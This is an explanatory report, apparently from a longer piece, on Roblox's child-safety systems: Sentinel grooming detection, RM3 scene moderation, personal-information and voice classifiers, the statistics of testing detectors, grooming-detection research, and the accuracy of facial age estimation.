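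Open Source For You's *Roblox Open-Sources AI Safety Models* reports that Sentinel's share rose to nearly 70% in the year to 7 August 2026. Sentinel may have improved and found grooming that Roblox would otherwise have missed, but the share would also have risen if Sentinel flagged the same cases before anyone reported them, or if users made fewer reports. Earlier detection could still protect children, but the percentage does not show how much harm happened before the flag. It also leaves out every case that neither Sentinel nor a user noticed. The harmful examples come from cases that moderators have already confirmed, so Sentinel may be weakest at recognising forms of grooming that nobody at Roblox has caught.

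The second version lets developers choose among six ways of combining scores. In one test, trying 324 combinations of settings raised the ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, from 0.894 to 0.996. Choosing the best of 324 results tends to exaggerate performance, so the improvement would need to be confirmed on conversations not used to choose the settings. ROC-AUC, however high, also does not measure the number of false alarms at the threshold a company uses.

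### Uploaded objects and live scenes

Roblox has more time to check an uploaded object. Its *Driving Civility and Safety for All Users* says that multimodal AI checks all images, videos, sounds and 3D models, with support from human reviewers. Signs of critical harm go to an investigation team. The company does not give accuracy figures for this review or say what share of uploads a person looks at.

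Players can still combine approved clothing, movements and drawings into something harmful. They updated their avatars an average of 274 million times a day in 2025. In early 2026 Roblox introduced real-time multimodal moderation, or RM3, to examine whole scenes as players create them. It is designed for scenes such as the simulated assault in *Public Bathroom Simulator*.

RM3 periodically captures what players see on their screens and scores those images together with the text, avatars and objects in the scene. It also looks for movement that differs from normal play, as safety chief Kaufman explained in Khaleej Times' *How safe is 'Roblox' for kids?* (2026). When the system repeatedly finds violations in one server, it closes that server and leaves the rest of the game running. The players' screens blur, and a message offers them a new server or a return to the Roblox home page. At first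 RM3 closed servers only for discrimination and for sexual or romantic content.

Before launching RM3, Roblox ran it in "shadow mode", where it flagged servers but did not close them. Human reviewers checked whether the flags were right and whether the system had missed anything. *Parents warned about child safety issues on Roblox after kidnapping case*, by Knutsson, quotes Kaufman as saying that RM3's evaluation of each scene has been "fully automated" since the launch. People still check samples of its decisions every day to estimate the false-positive rate, but Roblox has not published the results of these checks or of the trial.

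In March 2026, Roblox's *Safety Snapshot* (2026) put the number of servers closed at about 5,000 a day. Roblox's *New transparency into proactive safety protections in Creator Analytics* (2026), a post for game creators, gives the rate as 0.006% of daily servers. The wording is ambiguous, but if the rate refers to all servers, the two figures imply that Roblox was running about 83 million a day.

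Five thousand closures could be a large or small share of the sexual scenes on the platform. RM3 did not yet cover all playtime in March, and Roblox has not said how much it covered. The number of closures could rise because players created more harmful scenes, RM3 monitored more servers, or RM3 closed more servers by mistake. The number also does not measure how long children were in a server before it closed. A better measure would be the number of minutes children spent in harmful scenes, including scenes RM3 did not recognise.

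Closing a server also punishes everyone in it without necessarily removing the person responsible. Roblox says that it penalises individual users when it can link the violation to them, as with an avatar or a chat message, and that it is developing ways to do so more often.

### Game creators and player reports

The people who build Roblox's games do some of the moderation themselves. They can remove or ban players from their own games, and Roblox expects them to change features that attract bad behaviour, such as a drawing tool or custom avatar movements. They can now see a chart of how many of their servers RM3 has closed each day.

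Many creators were angry when that chart was announced. Some feared that players would deliberately trigger closures to damage a game. Others complained that they could not see what had caused a closure or who was responsible. Roblox said it monitored games for unusual numbers of closures, had people review the closures, and planned to offer creators a warning before a closure. The objections are reasonable, since a creator who sees only a daily total cannot easily tell a dangerous feature from a false alarm.

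Players can report things that the automated systems miss. Reports used to rely mainly on chat logs, which were of little use when the problem was visual. A newer tool takes a screenshot when a player starts a report. It also records where each avatar is by tracing imaginary lines from the player's viewpoint through the 3D scene, a technique called ray casting. For other objects, the tool temporarily copies the important parts of the scene so that the player can select the exact item.

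The reporting tool leads to the automatic removal of more than 19,000 avatars a month, according to Roblox (2026). About 19% of eligible reports in March 2026 included a player's markings on the image. The tool captured only a single moment, so it could miss abuse that depended on movement. Roblox planned to add short sequences later in the year.

The tool records the scene from the reporting player's device because the game can look different on the server. Players could fake evidence this way, so Roblox checks each report against other signals. A more basic limitation is that the tool depends on someone making a report. A child who believes a groomer is a friend has no reason to report them, and a child who is being threatened may be too frightened to.

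### Human reviewers and police referrals

Human reviewers at Roblox handle rare or complicated cases, appeals and investigations, and they label the examples that the models learn from. To check its labels, the company gives the same examples to several people and aims for at least 80% agreement. If they agree less often, it revises the policy or the training. Even at 80%, reviewers can disagree about one example in five, so some of a classifier's apparent errors in testing may be disputes about the right answer.

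Roblox says it uses AI only where it has "significantly higher" precision and recall than humans at scale. That standard is hard to judge because Roblox has not published the human scores, which might be low if people read one message at a time. Successful appeals provide new training examples, but mainly of harmless content that Roblox blocked. If the filter allows a grooming message, the company cannot learn from the mistake unless the recipient reports it.

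When analysts find evidence of child exploitation, Roblox can close the account and send a report to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which forwards reports to the police. Investigators need a report that makes clear what happened and how urgent the case is. In a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, Roblox (2026) said that staff had been able since January to quickly tag cases as "Sadistic Online Exploitation", the category that covers groups such as 764. The center had asked for clearer identification of these cases. A referral does not show that the police found the offender or that the child is safe.

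### How Fortnite, Minecraft and Call of Duty differ

Fortnite relies more on players to report abusive speech than Roblox does. Epic Games introduced voice reporting in 2023. Each player's device keeps the last five minutes of voice chat, and Epic receives the recording only if someone in the conversation makes a report. Reviewers get more context than a 15-second clip would give them, and the company hears far less private conversation. But the system offers little protection to a child who does not recognise grooming. Roblox's voice classifier could flag sexual remarks that nobody reported, although it would miss many of them.

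In the Java edition of Minecraft, players have been able to report chat messages to Microsoft's moderators since 2022. The game attaches a digital signature to messages so moderators can check who wrote them. People review the reports, and a ban can apply even on servers that Microsoft does not run. Otherwise, each community server's operator decides which filters to install and whether anyone monitors the chat, so recall measured on one server would be a poor guide to recall on another.

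ToxMod, a commercial tool from the American company Modulate, monitors voice chat in other companies' games. Activision began using it in the shooting game Call of Duty in 2023. ToxMod scores speech as players talk, using tone and context as well as words, and sends suspected violations to Activision with a category and a severity rating. Activision then decides on the penalty. Call of Duty is mainly for older players, so good results there would not show that ToxMod detects an adult grooming a ten-year-old. Outsiders can download and test Roblox's voice classifier but not ToxMod.

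### What open-source releases let outsiders check

Roblox has published the voice classifier, the personal-information classifier and the code for Sentinel, and in August 2026 it began distributing all three through ROOST. An outside researcher can test the voice classifier on new recordings to see whether it catches 68% of abusive clips in English. If it performs much worse for children's voices or a regional accent, the researcher can publish the evidence without Roblox's permission. Access was more restricted in December 2025, when anyone who wanted the first personal-information classifier needed its developers' approval, according to Microsoft's *roblox-roblox-pii-classifier*.

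Roblox also released a set of test conversations for the personal-information classifier. Some are harmless but resemble attempts to share personal details, which makes it harder for a classifier to score well by flagging everything suspicious. The classifier's second version has an F1 of about 89% on this test, and others can check that figure. But the conversations are synthetic, and Roblox produced both the test and the classifier. An independent test would need real conversations that Roblox had not chosen, which raises privacy problems.

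Sentinel is harder to test because the public release does not include Roblox's collections of harmful and harmless chat. Other companies have to supply their own examples, and the demonstration code uses a general-purpose embedding model. Roblox is clearly right to withhold children's conversations, but Sentinel's accuracy depends heavily on the examples it uses. A researcher who builds a new collection can find flaws in the method but cannot measure how well Sentinel works on Roblox.

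The same problem affects the published classifiers less, though Roblox may be running a newer version. When it released its first voice model in 2024, it was already testing an improved one. Its thresholds may also differ from the documented ones, and a company can change them without releasing a new model. The ROOST release includes neither the general text filter nor RM3, so outsiders have no comparable way to test those.

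Published code also cannot show whether Roblox has enough people to deal with what its systems flag. Suppose Sentinel flagged 1,000 users a day, including all 50 who were grooming children, but analysts had time to investigate only 200. If they chose cases at random, they would reach about ten of the 50. Sentinel's recall would be 100%, but about 40 groomers could keep talking to children. Roblox does not publish how many cases Sentinel flags each day, how many its analysts investigate or how long the others wait.

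## Testing a detector before relying on it

Before a detector affects anyone, a company should know roughly how much grooming the detector will miss and how many innocent people it will flag. To find out, the company defines the harm, collects and labels test conversations, checks that the labellers agree, and chooses a threshold. It then reports the results separately for different ages, languages and kinds of chat, and finally tries the detector on live conversations.

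### Defining and labelling the harm

A definition has to cover hard cases, such as a 17-year-old flirting with a 15-year-old, or an adult giving a child Robux and asking for nothing in return. Otherwise, labellers will decide them differently.

In 2012 PAN, which runs contests in text analysis, asked teams to find sexual predators in chat logs and to pick out the lines that revealed them. *Conversation Level Constraints on Pedophile Detection in Chat Rooms*, a paper by one of the teams, reports that the organisers did not say which lines counted as grooming, so the team had to write its own dictionary of suspicious expressions.

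Differing definitions also make comparisons between models misleading. On Roblox's internal test for personal information, its own classifier had an F1 of 91% and Llama Guard 4, a general-purpose safety model from Meta, had 22%. Roblox trained its classifier on its own rules, under which merely asking for personal information is a violation. Much of the gap may reflect those rules rather than a difference in how well the models interpret chat.

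The test set needs confirmed grooming conversations, a random sample of ordinary ones, and some harmless conversations that look suspicious, such as cousins swapping phone numbers. No offender should appear in both the test set and the training data, because the detector might recognise their style rather than the grooming. The set also needs enough grooming conversations to estimate recall precisely. If a detector flags 90 out of 100, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 94%.

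At least two people should label each conversation without seeing each other's answers. When harm is rare, two labellers can meet Roblox's target of 80% agreement by chance. If each labeller marked 10% of conversations as grooming at random, both would choose "harmless" for 81% of conversations and "grooming" for 1%, so they would agree on 82%.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between labellers, corrected for chance. If p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance, kappa is (p − c) / (1 − c). It equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If labellers agreed on 90% of conversations but would have agreed on 82% by chance, kappa would be only 0.44. Roblox had more than one reviewer check the test data behind its 98% recall for personal information, but it has not published how often they agreed.

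### Choosing a threshold when grooming is rare

If a platform has 10 million conversations a day and 100 of them are grooming, a detector with 90% recall finds 90. If its false-positive rate is 0.1%, it also wrongly flags about 10,000 harmless conversations. Its precision is then 90 out of about 10,090, or about 0.9%.

For half its flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only 90 harmless conversations a day. That requires a false-positive rate of about 0.0009%, roughly 110 times lower. The table shows the effect of different rates, assuming a reviewer spends ten minutes on each flag. All figures are illustrative.

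| False-positive rate | Grooming found | Harmless conversations flagged | Precision | Review time per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 100,000 | 0.09% | 16,700 hours |
| 0.1% | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% | 1,700 hours |
| 0.01% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% | 180 hours |
| 0.0009% | 90 | 90 | 50% | 30 hours |

The table is generous in keeping recall at 90%, since a stricter threshold usually misses more grooming.

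At a rate of 0.1%, the company would need about 210 reviewers working eight-hour shifts every day. More than 99 of every 100 conversations they read would be harmless, and people who rarely see a real case may start to dismiss the ones they do see. A second automated check that kept 95% of the grooming conversations and removed 99% of the harmless ones would leave reviewers with about 186 flags a day, 46% of them correct. It would need different information from the first, such as the account's history, because a similar model reading the same messages would probably make many of the same mistakes.

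Automatic bans would be indefensible at this precision because the platform would ban about 111 innocent people for every groomer. A milder response, such as delaying a friend request or showing the child a warning, does much less harm when the detector is wrong. A company can therefore set a low threshold for warnings and a higher one for human review, and have people decide on permanent bans and police reports.

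Very low false-positive rates are also hard to prove. If a detector raises no false alarms on n harmless conversations, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 0.0009% would take about 333,000 harmless conversations without a false alarm. A test set used by several research groups has 11,733 harmless conversations. A detector that raises no false alarms on those could still produce about 2,600 a day on the imaginary platform.

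The company should choose the threshold on one set of labelled conversations and measure performance on another. Chehbouni, De Cock and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Privacy in the Early Detection of Sexual Predators*, did both on the same set, which tends to make results look better than they are. They raised the threshold until the false-positive rate was 1%. For their conventionally trained model, precision rose from 62% to 88%, recall fell from 95% to 83%, and warnings came later. They accepted the lower recall and later warnings because a false accusation can do serious harm, and they feared that a detector would mistake lawful sexual conversations, such as those of sex workers, for grooming.

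### Scoring how early a warning comes

A chat filter assesses each message once, while a grooming detector has to reassess the conversation after every new message to determine whether a warning is justified. *Early Detection of Sexual Predators in Chats* (Vogt, Leser and Akbik, 2021) specifies that the detector can never classify a conversation as safe while the conversation is still going on.

A detector that checks every message has more chances to raise a false alarm in a longer conversation. If it had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm on each message, independently of the others, it would flag about 18% of harmless 200-message conversations. A false-positive rate therefore means little unless the company says whether it applies to messages, conversations or users.

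Waiting for more messages usually makes a warning more accurate, but it also gives the offender more time. Vogt and colleagues score this trade-off with a penalty that grows with l, the number of messages sent before the warning:

penalty(l) = −1 + 2 / (1 + e^(−p(l − 1)))

A warning at the first message has a penalty of 0, and the constant p sets how quickly the penalty rises after that. If the tester chooses p so that a warning at message 101 has a penalty of 0.5, a warning at message 201 has a penalty of 0.8. The detector's speed is 1 minus the median penalty across the grooming conversations it caught. Multiplying speed by F1 gives the latency-weighted F1. With this p, a detector with an F1 of 0.80 and a median warning at message 101 would score 0.40.

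This score is useful for comparing models, but it measures delay in messages, and a parent would care whether the warning came before harm. A child might send a sexual image after 15 messages or after 1,500. Because the score uses a median, nearly half of the warnings could come too late to help without affecting it. A platform should instead report the share of all grooming conversations that it flagged before the first sexual request, sexual image or move off the platform.

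### Grooming-detection research since 2012

The 2012 competition gave researchers shared data, including a training set of 66,914 conversations and 97,671 users, of whom 142 were labelled predators. PAN's *Sexual Predator Identification 2012* reports that the best team at identifying predators scored 0.93 out of 1 on a version of F1 that gives more weight to precision. Finding the incriminating lines, which a reviewer would need to check an accusation quickly, was much harder. The best score was 0.48, on a measure that favours recall, and the team that had won the first task scored 0.0002.

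The competition was about identifying offenders after the chats had taken place. The organisers had cut the chats into short, unordered pieces, so nobody could measure how early a system would have raised the alarm. Vogt and colleagues therefore built a new dataset, PANC, from 497 complete grooming chats and the harmless pieces from the competition. They trained BERT, an early language model, to judge 50 messages at a time, and their system raised a warning when enough of the last ten judgements were positive. Their best system had an F1 of 0.89 and a latency-weighted F1 of 0.81. They stressed that it was not ready for real use.

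In *Revisiting Early Detection of Sexual Predators via Turn-level Optimization*, An, Ryu and colleagues (2025) used labels for individual messages. They rewarded their model for early warnings but penalised it for warning before the offender had said anything risky. They tested it on a set in which grooming was rarer, then removed most of the harmless chats and tested it again.

| Test | Share that was grooming | Recall | Precision |
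|---|---|---|---|
| Vogt and colleagues, best system | 11% | 96% | 82% |
| Chehbouni and colleagues, conventional training, 1% false-positive rate | About 11% | 83% | 88% |
| An and colleagues, reduced set | 9% | 98% | 82% |
| An and colleagues, full set | 0.6% | 98% | 48% |

The last two rows describe the same model. Its precision fell from 82% to 48% only because the full set had more harmless chats. Even in the full set, grooming was about 600 times as common as on the imaginary platform. The published figures imply that the model wrongly flagged about 56 of the 11,733 harmless chats, or 0.48%. At that rate, the imaginary platform would have about 48,000 false alarms a day.

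The difference in length between grooming chats and harmless ones also makes the task easier. In An and colleagues' test, grooming chats averaged 2,050 messages and harmless ones averaged 36. An alarm that went off at random, on average once every 500 messages, would flag 98% of chats with 2,050 messages but only 7% of those with 36. Some of the accuracy in these studies may come from the same effect. Even an "early" warning could come 400 messages into an average grooming chat, since the model typically gave its warning within the first fifth of the chat.

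An and colleagues treated exchanges of personal information as not yet risky, since ordinary conversations contain them too. This would be a poor choice on a gaming platform. An adult who asks a child for a Discord name may be about to move the conversation to where the platform can't monitor it, but under that labelling a warning at that point would probably count as premature.

Detectors can also miss coded language. *A Fuzzy Evaluation of Sentence Encoders on Grooming Risk Classification* (Bihani and Rayz, 2025) compared models' scores with human assessments of each chat's risk and found that the models missed cases where the offender spoke indirectly. This matters especially on Roblox, where the text filter blocks many explicit messages, leaving offenders with hints and code words.

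Most of these studies used small models of a type introduced in 2018 or 2019. Today's large language models would very likely interpret hints better, but confirming this would still require tests on realistic conversations.

### Can chats with decoys stand in for chats with children?

Nearly all the grooming chats in this research come from the Perverted Justice Foundation, whose adult volunteers posed as children in public chat rooms until 2019. To help convict offenders, the volunteers often encouraged them to be sexually explicit and arrange a meeting. A real child might hesitate or refuse, and the offender might then use persuasion or threats. Chehbouni and colleagues cite a 2018 comparison by Schneevogt, Chiang and Grant, which found that decoy chats lacked overt persuasion and sexual extortion. *Evaluating Language Models on Grooming Risk Estimation Using Fuzzy Theory* (2025) also notes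 that real victims, police officers and decoys use language differently, and criticises current models for not accounting for these differences.

The offenders in the data were real and believed they were talking to children, so a detector that looked mainly at their messages might also work on real cases. But those messages were partly replies to the decoy. If the decoy brings up sex, the offender doesn't need a subtle way to raise it, so the conversation gives the detector no example of one.

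The harmless chats may be an even bigger problem. They come from internet chat rooms and Omegle, a site that paired strangers, and some are sexual conversations between consenting adults. A detector trained on this material could learn to treat talk of homework and strict parents as a sign of grooming, because only the grooming chats include someone who is, or claims to be, a child. On Roblox, where most users whose age has been checked are under 18, it might constantly flag ordinary conversations.

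The direct test would be to train a detector on decoy chats and measure its recall on chats with real victims. Vogt and colleagues knew of only one earlier study that used real grooming chats. Those chats came from MovieStarPlanet, an online game for children, and are not public. In some countries, researchers cannot legally obtain such material.

Companies could test detectors themselves on harmful chat from real cases. Roblox already has about 13,000 such examples, and it could publish a detector's recall on them without releasing any child's messages. Until somebody does this, decoy chats are good enough for choosing the better of two methods, but they are not a sound basis for predicting recall on Roblox.

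### Reporting by group, and the gap between English and Arabic

A detector can have a high overall score and still barely protect some groups. Suppose a test has 900 grooming conversations in English and 100 in Arabic. A detector that catches 95% of the English ones and 30% of the Arabic ones has an overall recall of 88.5%. The overall score can also mislead if most of the test cases involve teenagers or come from one type of chat. PANC, for example, includes only conversations between two people, whereas first contact on Roblox usually happens in a game's chat with other players present.

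Language is the best-documented case. On 22 November 2026, Al Shouk reported in the UAE newspaper The National that Roblox could detect up to 98% of attempts to share personal information in English but still had no effective tools for moderating Arabic.

Roblox's first personal-information classifier had a recall of 98% at a false-positive rate of 1%. The test used real English chat, so it is fair evidence that the classifier could recognise most of the tricks Roblox's labellers knew about. It does not show that Roblox stops 98% of attempts to share personal information on the live platform, where users invent new tricks and the threshold may be different. The test also did not measure grooming, much of which involves no personal information, and Roblox did not report the result by age.

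Roblox's staff have sometimes left out these conditions. In PocketGamer.biz's *Roblox says "chat will remain off in the majority of the Middle East"* (2026), Mohamed El Sheakh, who manages the company's business in the region, said that the English technology "currently detects 98% of attempts" that could put players at risk. A parent could easily take that to describe what happens to their child's messages.

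Roblox does not appear to have published a comparable figure for Arabic text. It reported the first classifier's F1 as 94% for English and 83% across all languages. The 83% may well include English, in which case the average for other languages would be even lower. The second classifier covers 189 languages, but Roblox reports only combined scores. Its public test set is in English, according to WN Hub's *Roblox has released three of its artificial intelligence safety tools*.

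Roblox's voice classifier detects 68% of abusive clips in English but only 30% in Arabic at the same false-positive rate. Its precision is higher in Arabic, at 80% against 69%, even though it misses most of the abuse. The figures imply that this is because abuse was more common in the Arabic test set, at about 11% of clips compared with about 3% in English.

Roblox suspended chat in Arabic-speaking countries in the Middle East in September 2025, after talks with regulators. In April 2026, its safety chief, Matt Kaufman, said the company needed models that understood colloquial Arabic, "the way children actually speak day-to-day" (The National, *Roblox expands child safety controls but Middle East chat remains off*, 2026). Testing a detector on formal Arabic would therefore reveal little about how well it handles children's chat, and a fair test would need separate results for the main dialects.

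Turning chat off was a sensible precaution because it does not depend on a detector that might not work. But it also silences children in Dubai who chat in English, and does nothing to protect children in London who chat in Arabic. El Sheakh said that chat would stay off in most of the region until Arabic moderation was "closer to the maturity" of the English models, and neither he nor Kaufman gave a date. Nobody outside the company could tell when it had met that condition. A testable condition would set a minimum recall for each dialect at a stated false-positive rate. The same minimum should apply to every other language, since the voice classifier does no better in Czech, Greek or Hungarian than in Arabic.

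### Trying the detector on live conversations

A detector that passes these tests should next run on live chat without triggering automatic action, as Roblox did with its scene-moderation system. Reviewers check a random sample of the flags to measure precision. They must still act at once if they find a child in danger, so even a trial needs trained staff.

The number of flags can also reveal a problem with the test or the detector. If the labelled test predicted 1,000 flags a day and the detector produces 5,000, the test conversations probably did not resemble real ones. If it produces far fewer than predicted, it may be missing grooming, but finding the missed cases requires checking conversations it did not flag.

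People should also try to defeat the detector. Roblox asked moderators to find ways of sharing personal information that its classifier would miss, then used language models to create variations, such as "numb3r" for "number". It gave the same tools to people testing different versions and compared how often each version failed. This helped because the versions had begun to score so highly on the ordinary test that their results no longer distinguished them.

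Users provide further test cases after launch. Roblox looks for people whose messages the filter blocked several times before one got through, since they may have found a loophole. If the company only adds these messages to the training data, it will fix the loophole but not know how common such failures are. It should keep some of them for testing, and repeat the full test whenever it changes the model, the threshold or the way chat works.

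## Checking ages and limiting who can contact a child

A platform can block chat between a 30-year-old and an 11-year-old without having to detect grooming. The rule blocks every message between them, so an offender can't get around it with hints or code words. But the platform has to know both users' ages. Since January 2026, Roblox has required an age check from everyone who wants to chat.

### How Roblox works out a user's age

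Facial age estimation uses a model to estimate a user's age from a selfie. Developers train the model on photographs of people whose ages they know. The model does not need to identify the user, but the check still involves collecting pictures of children's faces. An outside company, Persona, supplies Roblox's technology. According to Roblox's *About Facial Age Estimation*, the result puts the user in one of six age groups: under 9, 9 to 12, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, 18 to 20, or 21 and over.

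An identity document shows a person's date of birth, while a face check only estimates their age. Roblox told Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, in spring 2026 that adults whose age the face check misjudges can repeat it once or show a document. Few young children have photo ID, so the face check matters most for them.

Along with the checks, Roblox (2025) announced that a parent who has linked an account to their child's can correct the child's age once. A parent knows the child's birthday, so the correction should be more accurate than any model's estimate, if the adult really is the parent and tells the truth.

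Roblox may also ask for another age check if someone classed as a young child behaves like a teenager or an adult on the platform over time. This could catch mistakes made by the camera check, but only after the person has used the account for a while. Roblox did not tell Ofcom how many users it had rechecked or how many of them had changed age group.

The share of Roblox's daily users who had completed an age check rose from 45% at the end of January 2026, as PPC Land reported, to 64% at the end of September. The remaining 36%, about 50 million people a day, cannot chat. The September share was 80% in Australia and 75% in both the United States and Britain, according to Mobilegamer.biz. Roblox also put it at more than 80% for users aged 13 to 17, but that figure is less certain because Roblox has to rely on typed birth dates to count the teenagers who have not had a check.

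### Kids, Select and standard accounts

Roblox (2026) introduced two types of children's account worldwide in June 2026. Children aged 5 to 8 get Roblox Kids, which offers only games with the two lowest maturity ratings, Minimal and Mild. Those aged 9 to 15 get Roblox Select, which adds games rated Moderate. A standard account requires an age check showing that the user is at least 16.

Both types of children's account exclude social hangouts, games with free-form drawing, and games about sensitive issues. Creators who want to reach these children must verify their identity, secure their accounts, and either pay a refundable fee or hold a Roblox subscription. Roblox then examines how users aged 16 and over play the game and what they report before it lets younger children in. Starting with older users is sensible, but a game could pass because they behave differently from younger children.

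Roblox lets only users it has checked as 16 or over see or share links to social media, which removes one easy way to move a conversation off the platform.

Roblox still uses typed birth dates to choose the account type for anyone who has not had an age check. An unchecked user who claims to be 40 gets a Select account without chat, but may still end up in the same server as a ten-year-old and can move their avatar there. The simulated assault in *Public Bathroom Simulator* needed only movement, so a restriction on chat could not have prevented it.

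### Who can chat with whom

The table's rules for children up to 15 come from Roblox's safety page as of September 2026. The rules for older users come from Roblox's spring response to Ofcom and may have changed since. Settings also vary by country.

| Age | Account | Ages they can chat with | Text chat in games | Chat outside games | Voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–8 | Kids | 5–12 | Off unless a parent turns it on | None | None |
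| 9–12 | Select | 5–15 | On | Trusted friends only | None |
| 13–15 | Select | 9–17 | On | Trusted friends, and friends of a similar age | Off in games unless a parent turns it on; calls with trusted friends |
| 16–17 | Standard | 13–24 | On | On | On in games; trusted friends only elsewhere |
| 18 and over | Standard | 16 and over | On | On | On |

Roblox has tightened one rule for children since spring. It had told Ofcom that users aged 13 to 15 had voice chat in games, but a parent now has to turn it on. One-to-one chat within games is also off for all Select accounts unless a parent allows it.

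Parents could easily misunderstand how much control they have. The June announcement said that they could change chat settings until their child turned 16. According to the safety page, they can switch chat off completely only for children under 13. Parents of a 14-year-old can control one-to-one chat and voice in games, but not the ordinary text chat that everyone of a suitable age in the game can read.

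Roblox's rules for older users are not quite consistent. A 40-year-old may chat with anyone aged 16 or over, but a 16-year-old may chat only with people up to 24. Presumably the stricter limit applies. The oldest age group on Roblox's help page is 21 and over, so it is also unclear how Roblox enforces a limit at 24, unless it keeps each user's estimated age as well as their group.

Even if every age were correct, a 24-year-old stranger could talk to a 16-year-old by text and voice. Some overlap between minors and adults may be justified, since a strict division at 18 would separate school friends a few months apart in age, but an upper limit of 19 would meet most of that need.

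Users can also chat with "trusted friends" (formerly "Trusted Connections") outside their permitted age range. Users aged 13 or over can also talk with these friends by voice, according to a Roblox help page. Without such an exception, a father could not chat with his daughter. Parents can approve or refuse these friendships only until the child turns 13. After that, the exception relies largely on teenagers to judge whom to trust, and groomers work by winning that trust.

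Findings about Roblox's age bands would not apply to Fortnite or Minecraft, which have different rules. In 2022, Epic introduced "Cabined Accounts" for Fortnite and its other games. These accounts withhold chat from younger children until a parent agrees, but they relied on the birth date the player typed in. A community Minecraft server can put players of all ages in a single chat.

### What the 1.4-year figure covers

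Roblox told Ofcom that Persona's models had a mean absolute error of 1.4 years for users under 18. This is the average gap between a person's estimated and real age, whether the estimate was too high or too low. If a model judged a 10-year-old to be 12 and a 14-year-old to be 13, its mean absolute error would be 1.5 years. The Age Check Certification Scheme, a British company that certifies age checks, ran the test, so the result is better evidence than a supplier's own claim.

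Roblox's response does not give the number of people who took part in the test, their ages, the cameras they used, or the results for adults. An average error for everyone under 18 could hide a large error for eight-year-olds, for example. The response also does not break the error down by sex or skin tone, so parents of a dark-skinned girl cannot tell from it whether the check is as accurate for her as for other children.

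The average is one of several possible measures. A study of age assurance published by the DRCF, a forum of British regulators, also covers false-positive rates and "outcome error parity", which compares how often the method makes mistakes for different groups. The right measure depends partly on whether the method estimates an age or gives a yes-or-no answer. Roblox uses a numerical estimate to make a series of yes-or-no decisions, so it should publish the error rate for each decision.

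Independent tests of other models suggest that such differences are real. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested six algorithms on millions of photographs from government records. Error rates were almost always higher for women and girls than for men and boys. They also varied with the person's region of birth, which the institute used in place of skin tone. On visa photographs of people of many ages, the most accurate algorithm was off by an average of 3.1 years. These results are a good reason to ask for the same breakdown of errors for Persona's model, though they do not show how it performs.

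### What an average error means for one child

Suppose the 1.4-year mean absolute error applies at every age under 18, and the model's errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centered on zero. Their standard deviation is then the mean absolute error multiplied by √(π/2), or about 1.25, which gives about 1.75 years.

A child aged exactly 15 would pass as 16 if the model overestimated their age by at least one year (0.57 standard deviations), which would happen about 28% of the time. A child aged exactly 12 would pass only if the model overestimated their age by at least four years (2.28 standard deviations), which would happen about 1.1% of the time.

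| Exact age | Judged 16 or over | Judged 18 or over |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.1% | 0.03% |
| 13 | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| 14 | 13% | 1.1% |
| 15 | 28% | 4.4% |
| 16 | 50% | 13% |
| 17 | 72% | 28% |

About 11 in every 1,000 children who had just turned 12 would therefore get a standard account and be able to chat with adults aged up to 24, unless a parent or another check corrected the mistake. Narrow age groups also produce many smaller mistakes. A child of 14 and a half is in the middle of the 13-to-15 group, yet the model would put them in that group only about 61% of the time. These figures are illustrations, not measurements of Roblox's check. Real errors probably have some bias and may be larger for some ages than others.

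Platforms can help keep younger children out of an older group by setting a "challenge age", a minimum estimated age higher than the real limit. Ofcom recommended this for facial age estimation in July 2026, according to *Age Assurance*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin. If Roblox accepted users as 16 only when the model estimated their age as at least 18, the share of 15-year-olds who passed would fall from 28% to about 4%. But about 87% of users who had just turned 16 would fail and need another way to prove their age.

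A challenge age suits pornography sites better than it suits Roblox. When a pornography site wrongly judges an adult to be a child, the adult loses access and no child is at greater risk. On Roblox, the same mistake could place the adult among children. With a challenge age of 18, about half of users who had just turned 18 would fail, and putting them all in the 13-to-15 group would make children less safe. It would be better to keep users whose age is in doubt out of chat with strangers of any age until a document or a parent confirmed their age.

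### The rare adult whom the check places among children

The 1.4-year figure covers only people under 18, so it doesn't measure accuracy for adults. Even an average for adults could hide the mistakes that matter most. Two models could both have a mean absolute error of 1.4 years. If one were wrong by exactly 1.4 years for everybody, it would never mistake a 24-year-old for a child. The other might be wrong by one year for 95% of people and by nine years for the remaining 5%. If half of those nine-year errors were underestimates, it would estimate that 2.5% of 24-year-olds were 15.

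Under the bell curve used above, the chance of a nine-year underestimate would be about one in seven million. But models can fail badly for reasons unrelated to their usual errors, such as poor lighting or an unusually young face, so a bell curve is least reliable for the largest errors.

Small error rates matter because so many adults use Roblox. About 24 million age-checked adults played on an average day in September 2026, if the age mix of checked users was the same as in June. If the check had put 0.1% of them in a group for under-16s, about 24,000 adults could have chatted with children as young as nine.

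Roblox could measure this directly by running its age check on a large sample of adults of known age and reporting how many it placed in each children's group. To show that the rate was below 1 in 10,000, the company would need to test about 30,000 adults and find no such mistakes.

### Whether the right person is playing and the rule works

An accurate age estimate describes only the person in front of the camera at the time of the check, and someone else may use the account later. Roblox acknowledged to Ofcom that people can use another person's account or share a device with siblings or adults, and it offered behavioural signals as a partial answer. A low average error in age estimates is not evidence that the person using an account is the person who was checked.

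Most adults whose age a model misjudges by chance have no interest in harming a child, but an adult who deliberately uses a child's account is more likely to. A thousand accidental errors could therefore do less harm than ten deliberate deceptions, and a test with cooperative volunteers would reveal only the accidental errors.

Random rechecks by an outside firm would show how often the person playing is not the person whose age was checked. Roblox's current rechecks cannot provide that figure, because the company chooses users whose behaviour looks suspicious. Some people would abandon their accounts rather than repeat the check, so the firm should report refusals separately.

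The contact rule needs separate testing with accounts of known ages, like the testing Australia's regulator has done. Testers should try the trusted-friend route as well as ordinary chat. Even a perfect result would not cover adults the platform had placed in the wrong age group.

### Does British law require these checks?

Britain's Online Safety Act requires online services to protect children from illegal and harmful content, and Ofcom enforces it. On 12 March 2026 Ofcom wrote to Roblox and the companies behind five other services popular with children. It asked for strict controls to stop adults from contacting children they do not know. It also wanted Roblox to use "highly effective age assurance" so that these protections would cover everyone under 18. Under Ofcom's guidance, a highly effective method must be technically accurate, robust, reliable and fair.

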